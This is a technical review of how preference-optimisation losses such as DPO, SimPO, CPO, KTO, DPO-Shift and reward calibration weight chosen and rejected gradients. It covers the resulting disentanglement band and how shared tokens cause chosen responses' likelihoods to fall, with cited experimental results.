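Many studies and filters judge how similar two responses are with measures that take less compute than gradients. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, does not need a model. However, it does not determine the sign of the inner product. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment data, "Positive." and "Negative." differ by one word, as do two full sentences containing those words, but the cosine became negative for the first pair and was positive for the longer responses. Edit distance also does not account for where a difference occurs, although changing a word early in a response alters the context of everything after it.

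Unlike edit distance, input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the model processes their context) can match words with similar meanings. But a token has the same input embedding wherever it appears. Dutulescu and colleagues give the example of a rejected calculation that contains a wrong "2". The chosen calculation also contains a "2", which is correct there, so a comparison of input embeddings treats the error as shared content.

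Hidden states, the representations inside the model, do take context into account, and the CHES score builds on them. Their connection to gradients is exact for the output layer. In the model that Yuan and colleagues analyse, where only that layer is trainable, a token's gradient is the product of its hidden state h and a prediction error e, which is the vector with a 1 for the token in the response and 0 elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. The inner product for two tokens is therefore

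g_i · g_j = (h_i · h_j)(e_i · e_j).

Hidden-state similarity accounts for the first factor but not the second, the similarity of the errors. For example, two responses have the same hidden state at the point where they first differ. If the model gives each of the two candidate tokens a probability of one half, the errors are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The hidden states have a cosine of 1, but the gradients have a cosine of −1. A measure based on hidden states alone would therefore give these tokens the maximum similarity, even though training pushes their probabilities in opposite directions.

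NTHR, a reinforcement learning method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs in intent, uses both factors and so approximates the interaction without computing full gradients. It still leaves out the lower layers. Calculating ρ directly on a few hundred pairs would show how well any of these proxies predicts it for a given model and dataset. The direct calculation would also give the norm ratio, which a similarity score for text or embeddings does not contain.

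## How each loss weights the two gradients

The gradient similarity and the norm ratio depend on the model and the pair, while the loss sets the weights d_w and d_l on the two gradients. DPO makes these weights equal, but many other losses do not. As a result, the probabilities of two responses that both fall under DPO can both rise, or move in opposite directions, under another loss.

### One update rule for every loss

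Take any loss that depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities log π_θ(y_w | x) and log π_θ(y_l | x). By the chain rule, its gradient is a sum of g_w and g_l, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that log-probability. Let d_w be minus the first derivative and d_l the second, so that both are positive when the loss favours a likelier chosen response and a less likely rejected one. A gradient descent step of size η is then

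Δθ = η ( d_w g_w − d_l g_l )

Whatever its formula, the loss only sets how far the step goes along g_w and how far against g_l. Chen and colleagues use this result to compare losses that researchers had studied separately. Losses that weight individual tokens fit the same rule only if we replace g_w and g_l with weighted sums of token gradients.

The inner product of this step with each gradient gives the two changes:

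Δ log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ η ( d_w |g_w|² − d_l g_w · g_l )

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ η ( d_w g_w · g_l − d_l |g_l|² )

Suppose that ρ and both weights are positive, and write the inner product as ρ|g_w||g_l|. The chosen response does not fall if d_w|g_w| ≥ d_l ρ|g_l|, which means d_w/d_l ≥ ρR. The rejected response does not rise if d_w ρ|g_w| ≤ d_l|g_l|, which means d_w/d_l ≤ R/ρ. The intended outcome therefore requires

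ρR ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ R/ρ

This is the general form of the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely if the ratio of the weights is below the band, and more likely if it is above. For DPO, the ratio is 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier one, that R must lie between ρ and 1/ρ.

The upper edge of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower edge, which is a factor of 4 at ρ = 0.5, 1.23 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.02 at ρ = 0.99. As ρ approaches 1, the band narrows to the single ratio R. At ρ = 1 the gradients are parallel, and weights in the ratio R make them cancel and produce no update, so no choice of positive weights gives the intended outcome. If ρ is zero or negative, any two positive weights give it.

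Unequal weights also remove a guarantee. Under DPO the first-order change in the margin is never negative. In general it is

Δm ≈ η ( d_w |g_w|² + d_l |g_l|² − (d_w + d_l) g_w · g_l )

Inside the band this is never negative either, because the probability of the chosen response does not fall and that of the rejected one does not rise, but it can be negative outside the band.

### The weights in six losses

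In the table, u_w is the chosen response's log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model, and u_l is the same difference for the rejected response. The letter k stands for the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one, with no reference model, and s for the whole expression inside SimPO's logistic function.

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) | 1 |
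| IPO, as published | 2(1/(2τ) − m) | 2(1/(2τ) − m) | 1 |
| SimPO | (β/\|y_w\|) σ(−s) | (β/\|y_l\|) σ(−s) | \|y_l\|/\|y_w\| |
| CPO | βσ(−βk) + λ | βσ(−βk) | 1 + λ/(βσ(−βk)) |
| KTO, simplified | λ_w σ(u_w)σ(−u_w) | λ_l σ(u_l)σ(−u_l) | λ_w/λ_l at the start, then varies |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−u_w) | σ(u_l) | 1 at the start, then varies |

Both IPO weights become negative once the margin exceeds its target, because minimising the loss then reduces the margin. Their ratio is still 1, but every movement reverses direction, so the band no longer describes the outcome.

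IPO's ratio of 1 also applies only to the published loss. The per-token averaging in the TRL library divides each weight by the length of its response, which gives IPO the same ratio as SimPO. Chen and colleagues analyse the published formula and so give IPO equal weights, while Yuan and colleagues trained with TRL and so group it with SimPO. According to Yuan and colleagues, IPO's developers later said that averaging improved its performance.

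CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) adds λ log π_θ(y_w | x) to the quantity that training maximises. This increases d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. In their CPO runs, Meng and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. With β = 0.1 and two equally likely responses, d_w is 1.05 and d_l is 0.05, a ratio of 21. As k grows, the preference part of the loss shrinks while λ stays constant, so the ratio increases without limit. CPO then approaches SFT on the chosen response.

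These CPO figures assume that the added term sums log-probabilities over tokens, as the formula does. If the code instead averages the log-probabilities in that term over a 200-token response but still sums them in the preference part, the same λ gives a starting ratio of only 1.1. λ alone is therefore a poor measure of the term's strength.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so the table treats one of each as a pair. The table also uses a simplified form of the loss from Chen and colleagues, which leaves out β and a baseline term. Each weight is largest when the response is as likely as it was under the reference model, and shrinks as the response's probability rises or falls from there. If the probability of a chosen response has already fallen far, the gradient therefore does little to raise it again. Yuan and colleagues make no general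 prediction for KTO, because users tune λ_w and λ_l to each dataset.

DIL-BCE combines direct imitation learning (DIL) with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, and has a separate term for each response. If both log-probabilities fall by a from their reference values, the ratio of the preferred response's weight to the dispreferred response's becomes e^a, which is 2.7 for a fall of 1 and 148 for a fall of 5. If both rise by a, the ratio is e^(−a). The weights therefore counteract a joint movement in either direction, which DPO's fixed ratio cannot do.

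### The same pair under different weights

In the earlier example, the chosen gradient has norm 3, the rejected gradient has norm 5, and ρ is 0.8. The norm ratio is 1.67, so the band runs from 0.8 × 1.67 = 1.33 to 1.67/0.8 = 2.08. DPO's ratio of 1 is below this band, which is why the probabilities of both responses fall.

SimPO's ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. If the rejected response is twice as long, the ratio is 2, just inside the band. In units of ηd_l, the chosen response's log-probability then changes by 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 and the rejected one's by 2 × 12 − 25 = −1. If the rejected response is half as long, the ratio is 0.5, and both log-probabilities fall further relative to d_l than under DPO.

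| Ratio d_w/d_l | Example | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | SimPO, rejected response half as long | −7.5 | −19 | +11.5 |
| 1 | DPO | −3 | −13 | +10 |
| 1.67 | Equal to R | +3 | −5 | +8 |
| 2 | SimPO, rejected response twice as long | +6 | −1 | +7 |
| 21 | CPO, β = 0.1, λ = 1 | +177 | +227 | −50 |

The numbers in different rows are comparable only for the same step size and the same d_l, but the signs do not depend on either. In the CPO row, the margin shrinks. The inner product of 12 is larger than the chosen gradient's squared norm of 9, so a step along g_w raises the rejected response more than the chosen one. At a ratio of 21, the step against g_l is too small to offset this. For this pair, the margin shrinks at any ratio above 4.33.

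DIL-BCE starts at a ratio of 1, so the log-probabilities of both responses fall at first. Once the chosen log-probability has fallen by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.5, the ratio has reached 1.39, which is inside the band. If the gradients have not changed, the chosen log-probability then begins to rise again. Chen and colleagues allow for such a delay, writing that training can follow the desired path "possibly after an early stage".

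Whether SimPO's length normalisation helps depends on how gradient norms grow with length. If the norm is proportional to the number of tokens, SimPO's ratio |y_l|/|y_w| equals R, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. If the token gradients are similar in size but unrelated in direction, the norm grows with the square root of the length. When the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, R is then 1.41, so SimPO's ratio of 2 is too high by the same factor that DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Both ratios are in the band only if ρ is at most 0.71, so SimPO has no advantage in this case.

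Yuan and colleagues expect SimPO to do better than DPO when a dataset has a strong length bias. A test by Meng and colleagues fits that expectation, although it measured answer quality, not changes in log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues divided each term in the DPO loss by the length of its response. On a dataset with a strong length bias, this raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 21.0%. On a dataset where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, another Mistral model's win rate fell from 26.8% to 21.7%.

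### Loss by loss on a summarisation dataset

In their TL;DR runs on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Yuan and colleagues also trained with several losses that are not in the first table:

- R-DPO adds a correction for length to the DPO margin, but leaves both weights equal.
- SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive target, 1/β, and the rejected one towards −1/β. Its ratio is (1/β − log π_θ(y_w | x)) / (1/β + log π_θ(y_l | x)). With 1/β = 1,000 and both log-probabilities at −100, this is 1.22.
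- SLiC-HF and RRHF stop pushing on the margin once it reaches a threshold, and add a likelihood term on the chosen response.
- DPOP adds a penalty to DPO that applies only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

| Loss | Ratio d_w/d_l | Movement on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Both log-probabilities tended to fall |
| SPPO | Above 1 | Chosen rose, rejected fell |
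| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPOP | Raised by the term on the chosen response | Chosen rose consistently |
| SimPO, IPO | \|y_l\|/\|y_w\| | Both per-token averages fell |

Losses with a ratio of 1 lowered the log-probability of the chosen response, and losses that add weight to the chosen gradient raised it, which is consistent with the band. The SimPO and IPO results are harder to compare with the others because their plots show averages per token, while the other plots show sums over whole responses.

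These runs are only a loose test of the band, though. They used one configuration per loss and a learning rate of 0.000005 throughout, even though the losses multiply the gradients by very different amounts. The curves also average over many pairs, whereas the band applies to one pair at a time.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by plotting the band, the ratio of the weights and the two log-probabilities during training. On Pythia-410M, the ratio under DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and both responses became less likely. Under CPO, the ratio often reached or exceeded the upper edge, even though CPO's low ρ makes the band wide, and both responses became more likely. Under SimPO, the ratio stayed closer to the band and the results were mixed. These runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the band appears to be a useful guide even where its derivation is not exact.

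On Pythia-2.8B, DPO, IPO and SimPO all spent long stretches below the band. DDRO (direct density ratio optimisation), which unlike DPO has separate terms for the two responses, also left the band and did not give the intended movement. Separate terms let the two weights vary independently, but they do not keep the ratio where it needs to be for a given pair.

### Adding a likelihood term on the chosen response

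The simplest way to stop chosen responses from becoming less likely is to reward their likelihood directly, as CPO does. This always increases d_w/d_l, which helps if the ratio was below the band. But the term's weight, λ, is the same for every pair, and a value large enough to correct a pair with a large rejected gradient can make both responses more likely in a pair that needed no correction. This is a problem when training is meant to suppress unsafe responses.

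DPOP is more selective, because its penalty switches off when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. But the penalty is strong while it is on. Yuan and colleagues set its coefficient to 50, which makes the ratio at least 51. In the worked example, DPO would slightly lower the likelihood of the chosen response, the penalty would then sharply raise the likelihood of both responses, and the cycle would repeat. With small steps, the chosen response's likelihood stays near its reference value while the rejected response's likelihood falls on average, but larger steps overshoot.

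Raising the likelihood of chosen responses does not always improve a model's answers. Meng and colleagues added a likelihood term to SimPO and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. The added term lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%, closer to the 68.7% that the model scored before preference training.

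Other losses in the same comparison show a similar pattern. CPO kept GSM8K accuracy at 67.8% but had a win rate of only 34.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO scored 54.5% on GSM8K and 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. These losses differ in more than the likelihood term, so the SimPO result is clearer evidence. The term may keep the model close to text it could already produce, which would protect its arithmetic and limit how much its style can change. An alternative that leaves the loss unchanged is to filter out pairs whose responses are too similar.

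### Reducing the rejected weight

Instead of strengthening the push on the chosen response, a loss can weaken the push against the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected term inside the DPO loss by a factor f, usually below 1:

L = −log σ( β(u_w − f u_l) )

Differentiating the loss gives the rejected response's gradient f times the weight of the chosen response's, so d_w/d_l = 1/f. For the pair in the worked example, as f decreases, the chosen response's probability stops falling at f = 0.75, and the rejected response's probability starts to rise below f = 0.48.

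Yang and colleagues derive how one step of DPO-Shift differs from one step of DPO. The chosen log-probability ends up higher by (1 − f) times a positive multiple of g_w · g_l. The margin differs by (1 − f) times a positive multiple of (g_w · g_l − |g_l|²), which is usually negative, so the margin usually ends up smaller. In the worked example, f = 0.75 turns the change in the chosen log-probability from −3 to 0, but cuts the growth in margin from 10 to 6.75.

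They also checked the signs of these quantities on individual pairs from the UltraFeedback test set, using an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. Where it is negative, DPO-Shift raises the chosen response's probability less than plain DPO does. The inner product was smaller than the squared norm of the rejected gradient for 81.7% of pairs. For the remaining 18% or so, the first-order equations imply that a plain DPO step on the pair would not lower the rejected response's probability.

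In training runs on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, lowering f raised the probabilities of chosen responses but left the model ranking fewer test pairs correctly, as the derivation predicts. Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1. With f = 0.95, Llama's perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so those probabilities were about 0.22 and 0.05.

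This is a surprisingly large effect for a 5% change in one weight. In the worked example, f = 0.95 only changes the chosen response's movement from −3 to −2.4. The effect is probably larger here because DPO-Shift, unlike DPO, penalises a joint fall. If both log-probabilities drop by 100, u_w − u_l does not change, but u_w − 0.95u_l drops by 5, so the loss rises. A larger joint fall raises the loss further.

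The same arithmetic explains why f should not exceed 1 on ordinary data. With f = 1.05, lowering both u_w and u_l by 100 increases u_w − f u_l by 5, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making both responses less and less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried this value on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

DPO-Shift's gains in answer quality are modest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, Llama scored 6.51 with DPO, and three of the ten fixed values of f did better, with a best score of 6.74 at f = 0.9. For Qwen, no fixed value beat DPO's 6.88, although schedules that changed f during training reached 7.04. Setting f to 0.5 was worse than DPO for both models. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge had to consider how close each response came to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed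 to make chosen responses more likely.

A single f also does not account for differences between pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, computing the inner product for each pair beforehand, then setting f below 1 where the product is positive and above 1 where it is negative.

### Matching the weights to the gradients

The methods above choose the ratio without measuring the gradients. If the norms are known, a better choice is d_w/d_l = R, which lies inside the band for every positive ρ below 1. Dividing each gradient by its own norm has this effect:

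Δθ = C ( g_w/|g_w| − g_l/|g_l| )

Yuan and colleagues propose this update but report no experiments with it. To first order, it changes the chosen response's log-probability by C|g_w|(1 − ρ) and the rejected response's by −C|g_l|(1 − ρ), so the first rises and the second falls whenever ρ is below 1. In the worked example, the changes are 0.6C and −C. At ρ = 0.99 they would be only 0.03C and −0.05C, so each step still makes little progress when the gradients are very similar.

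Normalisation also has practical drawbacks. It requires computing separate gradients for the two responses in every pair. It scales up very small gradients, such as those of responses the model already predicts with confidence, which may amplify noise. Adam's rescaling can undo the guarantee.

Reward calibration, from Chen and colleagues, aims for the same ratio at lower cost, using the output-side norm estimates and running averages described earlier. It multiplies d_w by α and d_l by 1/α, where

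α = √( R / (d_w/d_l) )

The new ratio is exactly R, and the product of the two weights stays the same. The loss value also stays the same because the code rescales only the backward pass. In the worked example under DPO, α is 1.29. The chosen response now rises by 2.3 and the rejected one falls by 3.9, so the margin grows by 6.2 instead of 10.

The method also limits the correction according to the current ρ, to keep the ratio within the estimated band. In the plots, calibration usually moved the ratio towards the middle of the band, and the log-probabilities of chosen responses held steady or rose for more of the training run. With CPO on Mistral-7B, however, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities still fell together for short periods.

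Chen and colleagues then tested the models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks for the two 7B models and over four for Pythia-2.8B.

| Model | Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B | DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
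| Pythia-2.8B | SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |

Calibration gained DPO 12 points on Mistral-7B because the uncalibrated run failed. Without calibration, the model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, about what guessing would give. The starting model's average was 36.13, so calibration mainly preserved what the model could already do. With two epochs of training instead of one, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. Uncalibrated DPO failed after one epoch but not after two, which looks more like instability than a regular effect of DPO's weights.

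The results for Pythia-2.8B are better evidence of an ordinary benefit, since DPO, IPO and SimPO each gained about two points. However, DDRO got worse, and the individual benchmark scores have standard errors of up to almost three points. When another language model judged open-ended answers, calibrated DPO won 70.6% of comparisons against its baseline, while calibrated DIL-BCE won 51.4%. This fits the idea that calibration helps most when the original weights are far from R.

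Calibration can also make individual pairs worse, because it applies one correction to the whole batch. Suppose the running estimate of R is 1.67, but one pair has gradients of equal length and ρ = 0.8, so its band runs from 0.8 to 1.25. DPO's ratio of 1 would raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one, but the calibrated ratio of 1.67 raises both. Correcting each pair separately would avoid this, but would require measuring both gradients for every pair. Even then, R changes as the model learns, so the correction would need regular updates.

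## Shared tokens and differing tokens

Two responses to the same prompt usually share many tokens, and each shared token affects the inner product of g_w and g_l. The effect depends on the token's position relative to the first difference between the responses and on how confidently the model predicts the token.

### What one pair of tokens contributes

The inner product has one term for every pair of a chosen token and a rejected token. In the output layer, each term is the hidden-state similarity h_i · h_j times the prediction-error similarity e_i · e_j. The terms factor this way because the layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the gradient for a row is the hidden state multiplied by that token's entry in the prediction error.

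Suppose the chosen token is a, where the model's distribution is p, and the rejected token is b, where its distribution is q. Multiplying out the errors gives

e_i · e_j = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_v p(v)q(v)

If the two tokens are the same, the error factor is at least (1 − p(a))(1 − q(a)), which is never negative. So as long as the hidden states have a positive inner product, a word that occurs in both responses always adds to g_w · g_l, even if it occurs at different positions. The amount depends on how confident the model was in the word. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1 both times, the error factor is at least 0.81, and if it gave 0.99 both times, the error factor is at most 0.0002.

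If the tokens differ, the factor can have either sign. It is negative when each token was a likely alternative to the other. It is positive when both tokens were unlikely and the model gave most of its probability to the same third token. For example, if the model gives the third token a probability of 0.9 and each of the two differing tokens 0.05 in both places, the factor is 0.715.

Razin and colleagues found that the error factors were mostly positive for three models of one to eight billion parameters on two preference datasets. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the hidden-state inner products between different responses were also positive. These findings help explain why g_w and g_l usually have positive similarity even when the two responses are separate answers. The similarity can still be negative, because a few large negative terms can outweigh many small positive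 ones.

### Responses of a single token

Yuan and colleagues begin with the simplest case, in which each response is one token and only the output layer is trained. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so they have the same hidden state h. Yuan and colleagues also assume that supervised fine-tuning has left the probability spread evenly over M tokens, including the two candidates.

Each of the M − 2 tokens that neither response uses then contributes 1/M² to the product of the errors. Each of the two candidates contributes −(1/M)(1 − 1/M). The total is −1/M, so

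g_w · g_l = −|h|²/M, and |g_w|² = |g_l|² = (M − 1)|h|²/M

The inner product of the two gradients is negative, so the pair separates as intended. The chosen log-probability rises by C|h|² and the rejected one falls by C|h|², whatever the number of candidates M. The angle between the gradients does depend on M. Its cosine is −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two candidates, −0.11 for ten and about −0.001 for a thousand, so the gradients are close to perpendicular when there are many candidates.

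The even spread simplifies the algebra but is not necessary for the result. For any distribution p, the chosen token's log-probability changes by C|h|²(1 − p(y_w) + p(y_l)) and the rejected token's by −C|h|²(1 + p(y_w) − p(y_l)), so the first cannot fall and the second cannot rise. In the example with 0.9 on a third word, the two gradients have a cosine of 0.42, but the log-probabilities still move in opposite directions because the gradients have the same length. Razin and colleagues prove the result for the chosen token. The result depends on the frozen hidden state, because they also find single-token pairs whose chosen token becomes less likely when all parameters are trained.

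### A shared beginning

If the two responses differ only in their last token, their gradients are g_w = A + b_w and g_l = A + b_l, where A is the summed gradient of the shared tokens and b_w and b_l are the gradients of the last tokens. The DPO step follows the difference g_w − g_l = b_w − b_l, so the shared tokens' gradients cancel exactly in any architecture, provided dropout is off.

Its probability can still change, because the step moves parameters that the earlier tokens also use. To first order, the log-probability of the shared beginning changes by C times A · (b_w − b_l). Both responses contain it, so both move by that amount in addition to the change at the last token. Under the assumptions of the single-token case, with h now the hidden state before the last token, the changes in units of C are

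- chosen response: |h|² + A · (b_w − b_l)
- rejected response: −|h|² + A · (b_w − b_l)

If the absolute value of the common term is larger than |h|², the probabilities of both responses rise or both fall, even though the last token's probability moves in the right direction in each. Yuan and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the shared beginning is long.

In the output-layer model, b_w − b_l is zero in every row except those of the two words that differ. An earlier token therefore contributes only if it is one of those words, or if the model gave them different probabilities at that point. Suppose the responses end in "positive" and "negative", and "negative" has already occurred in the shared part. Lowering the probability of "negative" at the end also lowers it at the earlier position, in both responses. Even a hundred earlier tokens would have almost no effect if neither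 word was likely at those positions.

How much of the shared beginning's gradient A cancels also depends on the loss. If the loss weights the preferred response's gradient by d_w and the dispreferred response's by d_l, then (d_w − d_l)A remains in the step. For CPO this difference is always λ, so the shared beginning receives λ times the push it would get from supervised fine-tuning. SimPO pushes the probability of a shared beginning up if the dispreferred response is longer than the preferred one, and down if it is shorter.

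### A difference in the middle

When the differing token is followed by more shared text, the later tokens are the same but their contexts are not. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses of equal length that differ only at position m. They use a model in which the scores for the next token are themselves the trainable parameters at each position, so that a change at one position has no effect on the others. One DPO step then does the following to the chosen response:

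- Before m, the gradients cancel and the probabilities do not change.
- At m, the chosen token's log-probability rises by 1 − s(y_w) + s(y_l) in units of C, where s(y_w) and s(y_l) are the probabilities of the two contested tokens. (The theorem in the main text swaps these two probabilities, but the proof in the appendix has them the right way round.)
- After m, the shared tokens can become less likely.

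For example, suppose only two words are plausible at the next position. The model gives the shared word a probability of 0.9 after the chosen token and 0.6 after the rejected token, so the prediction errors are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.4). For the shared word in the chosen response, its own gradient raises its log-probability by 0.02, but the step against the same word in the rejected response lowers it by 0.08, a net change of −0.06. In the rejected response, the word's log-probability changes by 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24.

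If the model gave the contested tokens equal probability, the chosen token gains 1 at position m. Seventeen later words like the one in the example would cancel this gain, and the chosen response as a whole would become less likely.

The result depends on the model being more confident in the shared words after the chosen token than after the rejected one. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, the chosen copy rises by 0.24 and the rejected copy by 0.06. Yuan and colleagues therefore assume that, at every later position, the model gives the shared word at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and gives every other word at most as much. They take this assumption from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the DPOP loss. The assumption is plausible when the rejected token is a mistake that makes the rest of the text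 surprising, such as a wrong number in a calculation that then continues correctly. It is less obvious when the rest reads equally well after either token.

The proof also assumes that the two copies of a later word share the same score parameters even though they follow different contexts, which amounts to giving both contexts the same hidden state. If the model had separate scores for each context, the two copies would use separate parameters. Their gradients would then be perpendicular, and the probability of the chosen copy would rise.

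In the output-layer model, if the two hidden states have equal length and cosine κ, the chosen copy in the example changes by 0.02 − 0.08κ, in units of C|h|², so it falls only if κ is above 0.25. If the model's confidence differs less between the contexts, at 0.9 and 0.85, κ has to exceed 0.67. A one-word edit probably leaves later hidden states similar enough in many cases, but this depends on the model, and shared wording alone does not guarantee it.

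### Edit distance as a warning sign

Pal and colleagues observed that the chosen response's log-probability fell under DPO when the edit distance between the two responses was small. Razin and colleagues report that Pal's group showed this in controlled settings and proposed low edit distance as a cause of likelihood displacement.

Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on ordinary preference data. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by normalised edit distance, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from most to least similar, and trained a model with DPO on each subset. The chosen responses became more likely on average in almost every subset, and only slightly less likely in the others. Edit distance did not predict which subsets would show displacement.

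The two findings are compatible. A shared beginning and a shared ending reduce edit distance equally, but in DPO the gradients from the beginning cancel, while those from the ending can lower the probability of the chosen response. The ending has this effect only if the model's confidence in it differs between the two contexts in the right direction. Shared words that the model predicts with near certainty in both contexts have little effect, however many there are.

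### Sentiment labels with GPT-2

Yuan and colleagues tested their predictions by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. Each prompt was a tweet, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The chosen response gave the correct sentiment, and the rejected response gave the opposite one. They ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with four versions of the responses. The table shows the chosen response for a positive tweet.

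| Format | Chosen response | Cosine of g_w and g_l | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Fell quickly, then stayed negative | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Positive | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Positive, and higher than for the short suffix | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Not plotted | No rise reported |

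For the last format, Yuan and colleagues published a heat map of the cosines between the gradients of individual tokens in one pair of responses. The cosine between "positive" and "negative" was below zero. Cosines between identical words were much higher, and some were close to 1. They conclude that contrasting words reduce the entanglement between the two responses' gradients, while identical words increase it.

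The words "It has a" come before the two responses differ, so they have the same context in both. Their gradients are therefore identical, which makes their cosine in the heat map 1 by construction, and DPO cancels them. High cosines for these words are not evidence of harm. The relevant entries are those for "sentiment based on my judgement".

As the theory predicts, more shared words after the difference went with a higher cosine and a larger fall. The single-token case fits slightly less well, since the cosine became negative only during training, while the theorem makes it negative from the start. However, the theorem covers only the output layer, and the response as printed also ends in a full stop, which would be a shared token after the difference.

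A more serious problem is that the chosen log-probability fell in both suffix formats even though, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, the measured gradients met the condition for it to rise. This affects the explanation as well as the forecast, because the middle-token analysis attributes the fall to a first-order step that violates the condition, and according to the measurements, these pairs did not produce such a step.

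The experiment supports a link between shared endings, high similarity and falling log-probabilities of chosen responses. It does not establish that the token-level mechanism causes this link, partly because a longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can fall. The evidence for the link is also weak, because it comes from only three suffix lengths on one small model.

Interference between prompts could also have lowered the probability of the chosen responses. Every tweet in this dataset has the same two possible responses, so "Positive sentiment." is chosen for some prompts and rejected for others. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, such contradictory pairs lower the probability of each other's chosen token when the prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product, as they nearly always do. But the single-token format contains the same contradictions,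 and the probability of the chosen response rose there, so interference cannot be the whole explanation.

A direct test would take one plain gradient step on one pair and record the change in log-probability at each position. The analysis predicts no change before the word where the responses differ, a rise at that word, and falls after it. The published log-probability curves cover whole responses, so they could hide a different pattern.

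### Nearly correct solutions

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can share most of its steps with a correct one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several solutions to each question. Training then raises the probability of solutions that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

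Their equation for a correct solution contains the same products of hidden-state similarity and prediction-error similarity, summed over the tokens of every solution in the group. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also concludes, from the inner products of token gradients, that a token similar to one in a correct response helps that response if the token comes from a rewarded response, but can harm it if the token comes from a penalised one.

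For each question, Deng and colleagues generated eight solutions, took a single GRPO step from the original parameters and measured how the likelihood of the correct solutions changed. In three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, some correct solutions became only slightly more likely or became less likely. When they removed the part of the update that lowers the likelihood of incorrect solutions, the likelihood of many correct ones rose several times as much. The smallest gains occurred on questions where an incorrect solution was nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

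Each step used one question, so interference between questions cannot explain these results, though it might explain those of the sentiment experiment. The role of nearly correct solutions is less certain because the evidence for it comes from inspecting examples.

The push against incorrect solutions helped some correct solutions, which gained less without it. This can happen because terms with a negative inner product in the token sum turn the push into a benefit. Training Qwen-Math-1.5B without the push also lowered the average score by 1.3%.

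### Structured outputs

Pairs that differ in very few tokens are common when a model produces structured data. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) analyse such pairs in *TAB-PO*, using models that extract records from text and write them in JSON, a format built from braces, field names and values. The chosen response is the correct set of records. The rejected response is the same output with a small, realistic error, such as a missing record or a label replaced by one the fine-tuned model tends to confuse with it.

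Few tokens determine whether the answer is right. The scored labels, text spans and links make up about 20% of the tokens in PV-Miner, a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13% in SciERC, a dataset of scientific text.

The gradients of all tokens before the first difference cancel, including tokens the model is still uncertain about after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose two long responses first differ in their last record, and the model gives a rare label in the first record a probability of only 0.4. More supervised fine-tuning would raise that probability, but DPO provides no direct signal to do so because the rejected response contains the same label in the same context.

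If the log-probability of the shared beginning later fell from −5 to −50, both responses would lose the same amount and the DPO loss would not change. Training on the later tokens can therefore shift the probability of the shared beginning as a side effect, and the loss does not correct the shift.

Fodeh and colleagues identify two other problems that arise after the first difference between the responses. The braces and field names that both responses share follow different contexts, so their gradients no longer cancel, and part of the update goes to punctuation instead of the labels. They call this gradient dilution. The margin can also grow while an important chosen token becomes less likely, which they call preferred-token erosion. For example, if the log-probability of the correct label falls by 2, that of the other chosen tokens rises by 1 in total, and that of the rejected response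 falls by 5, the margin grows by 4.

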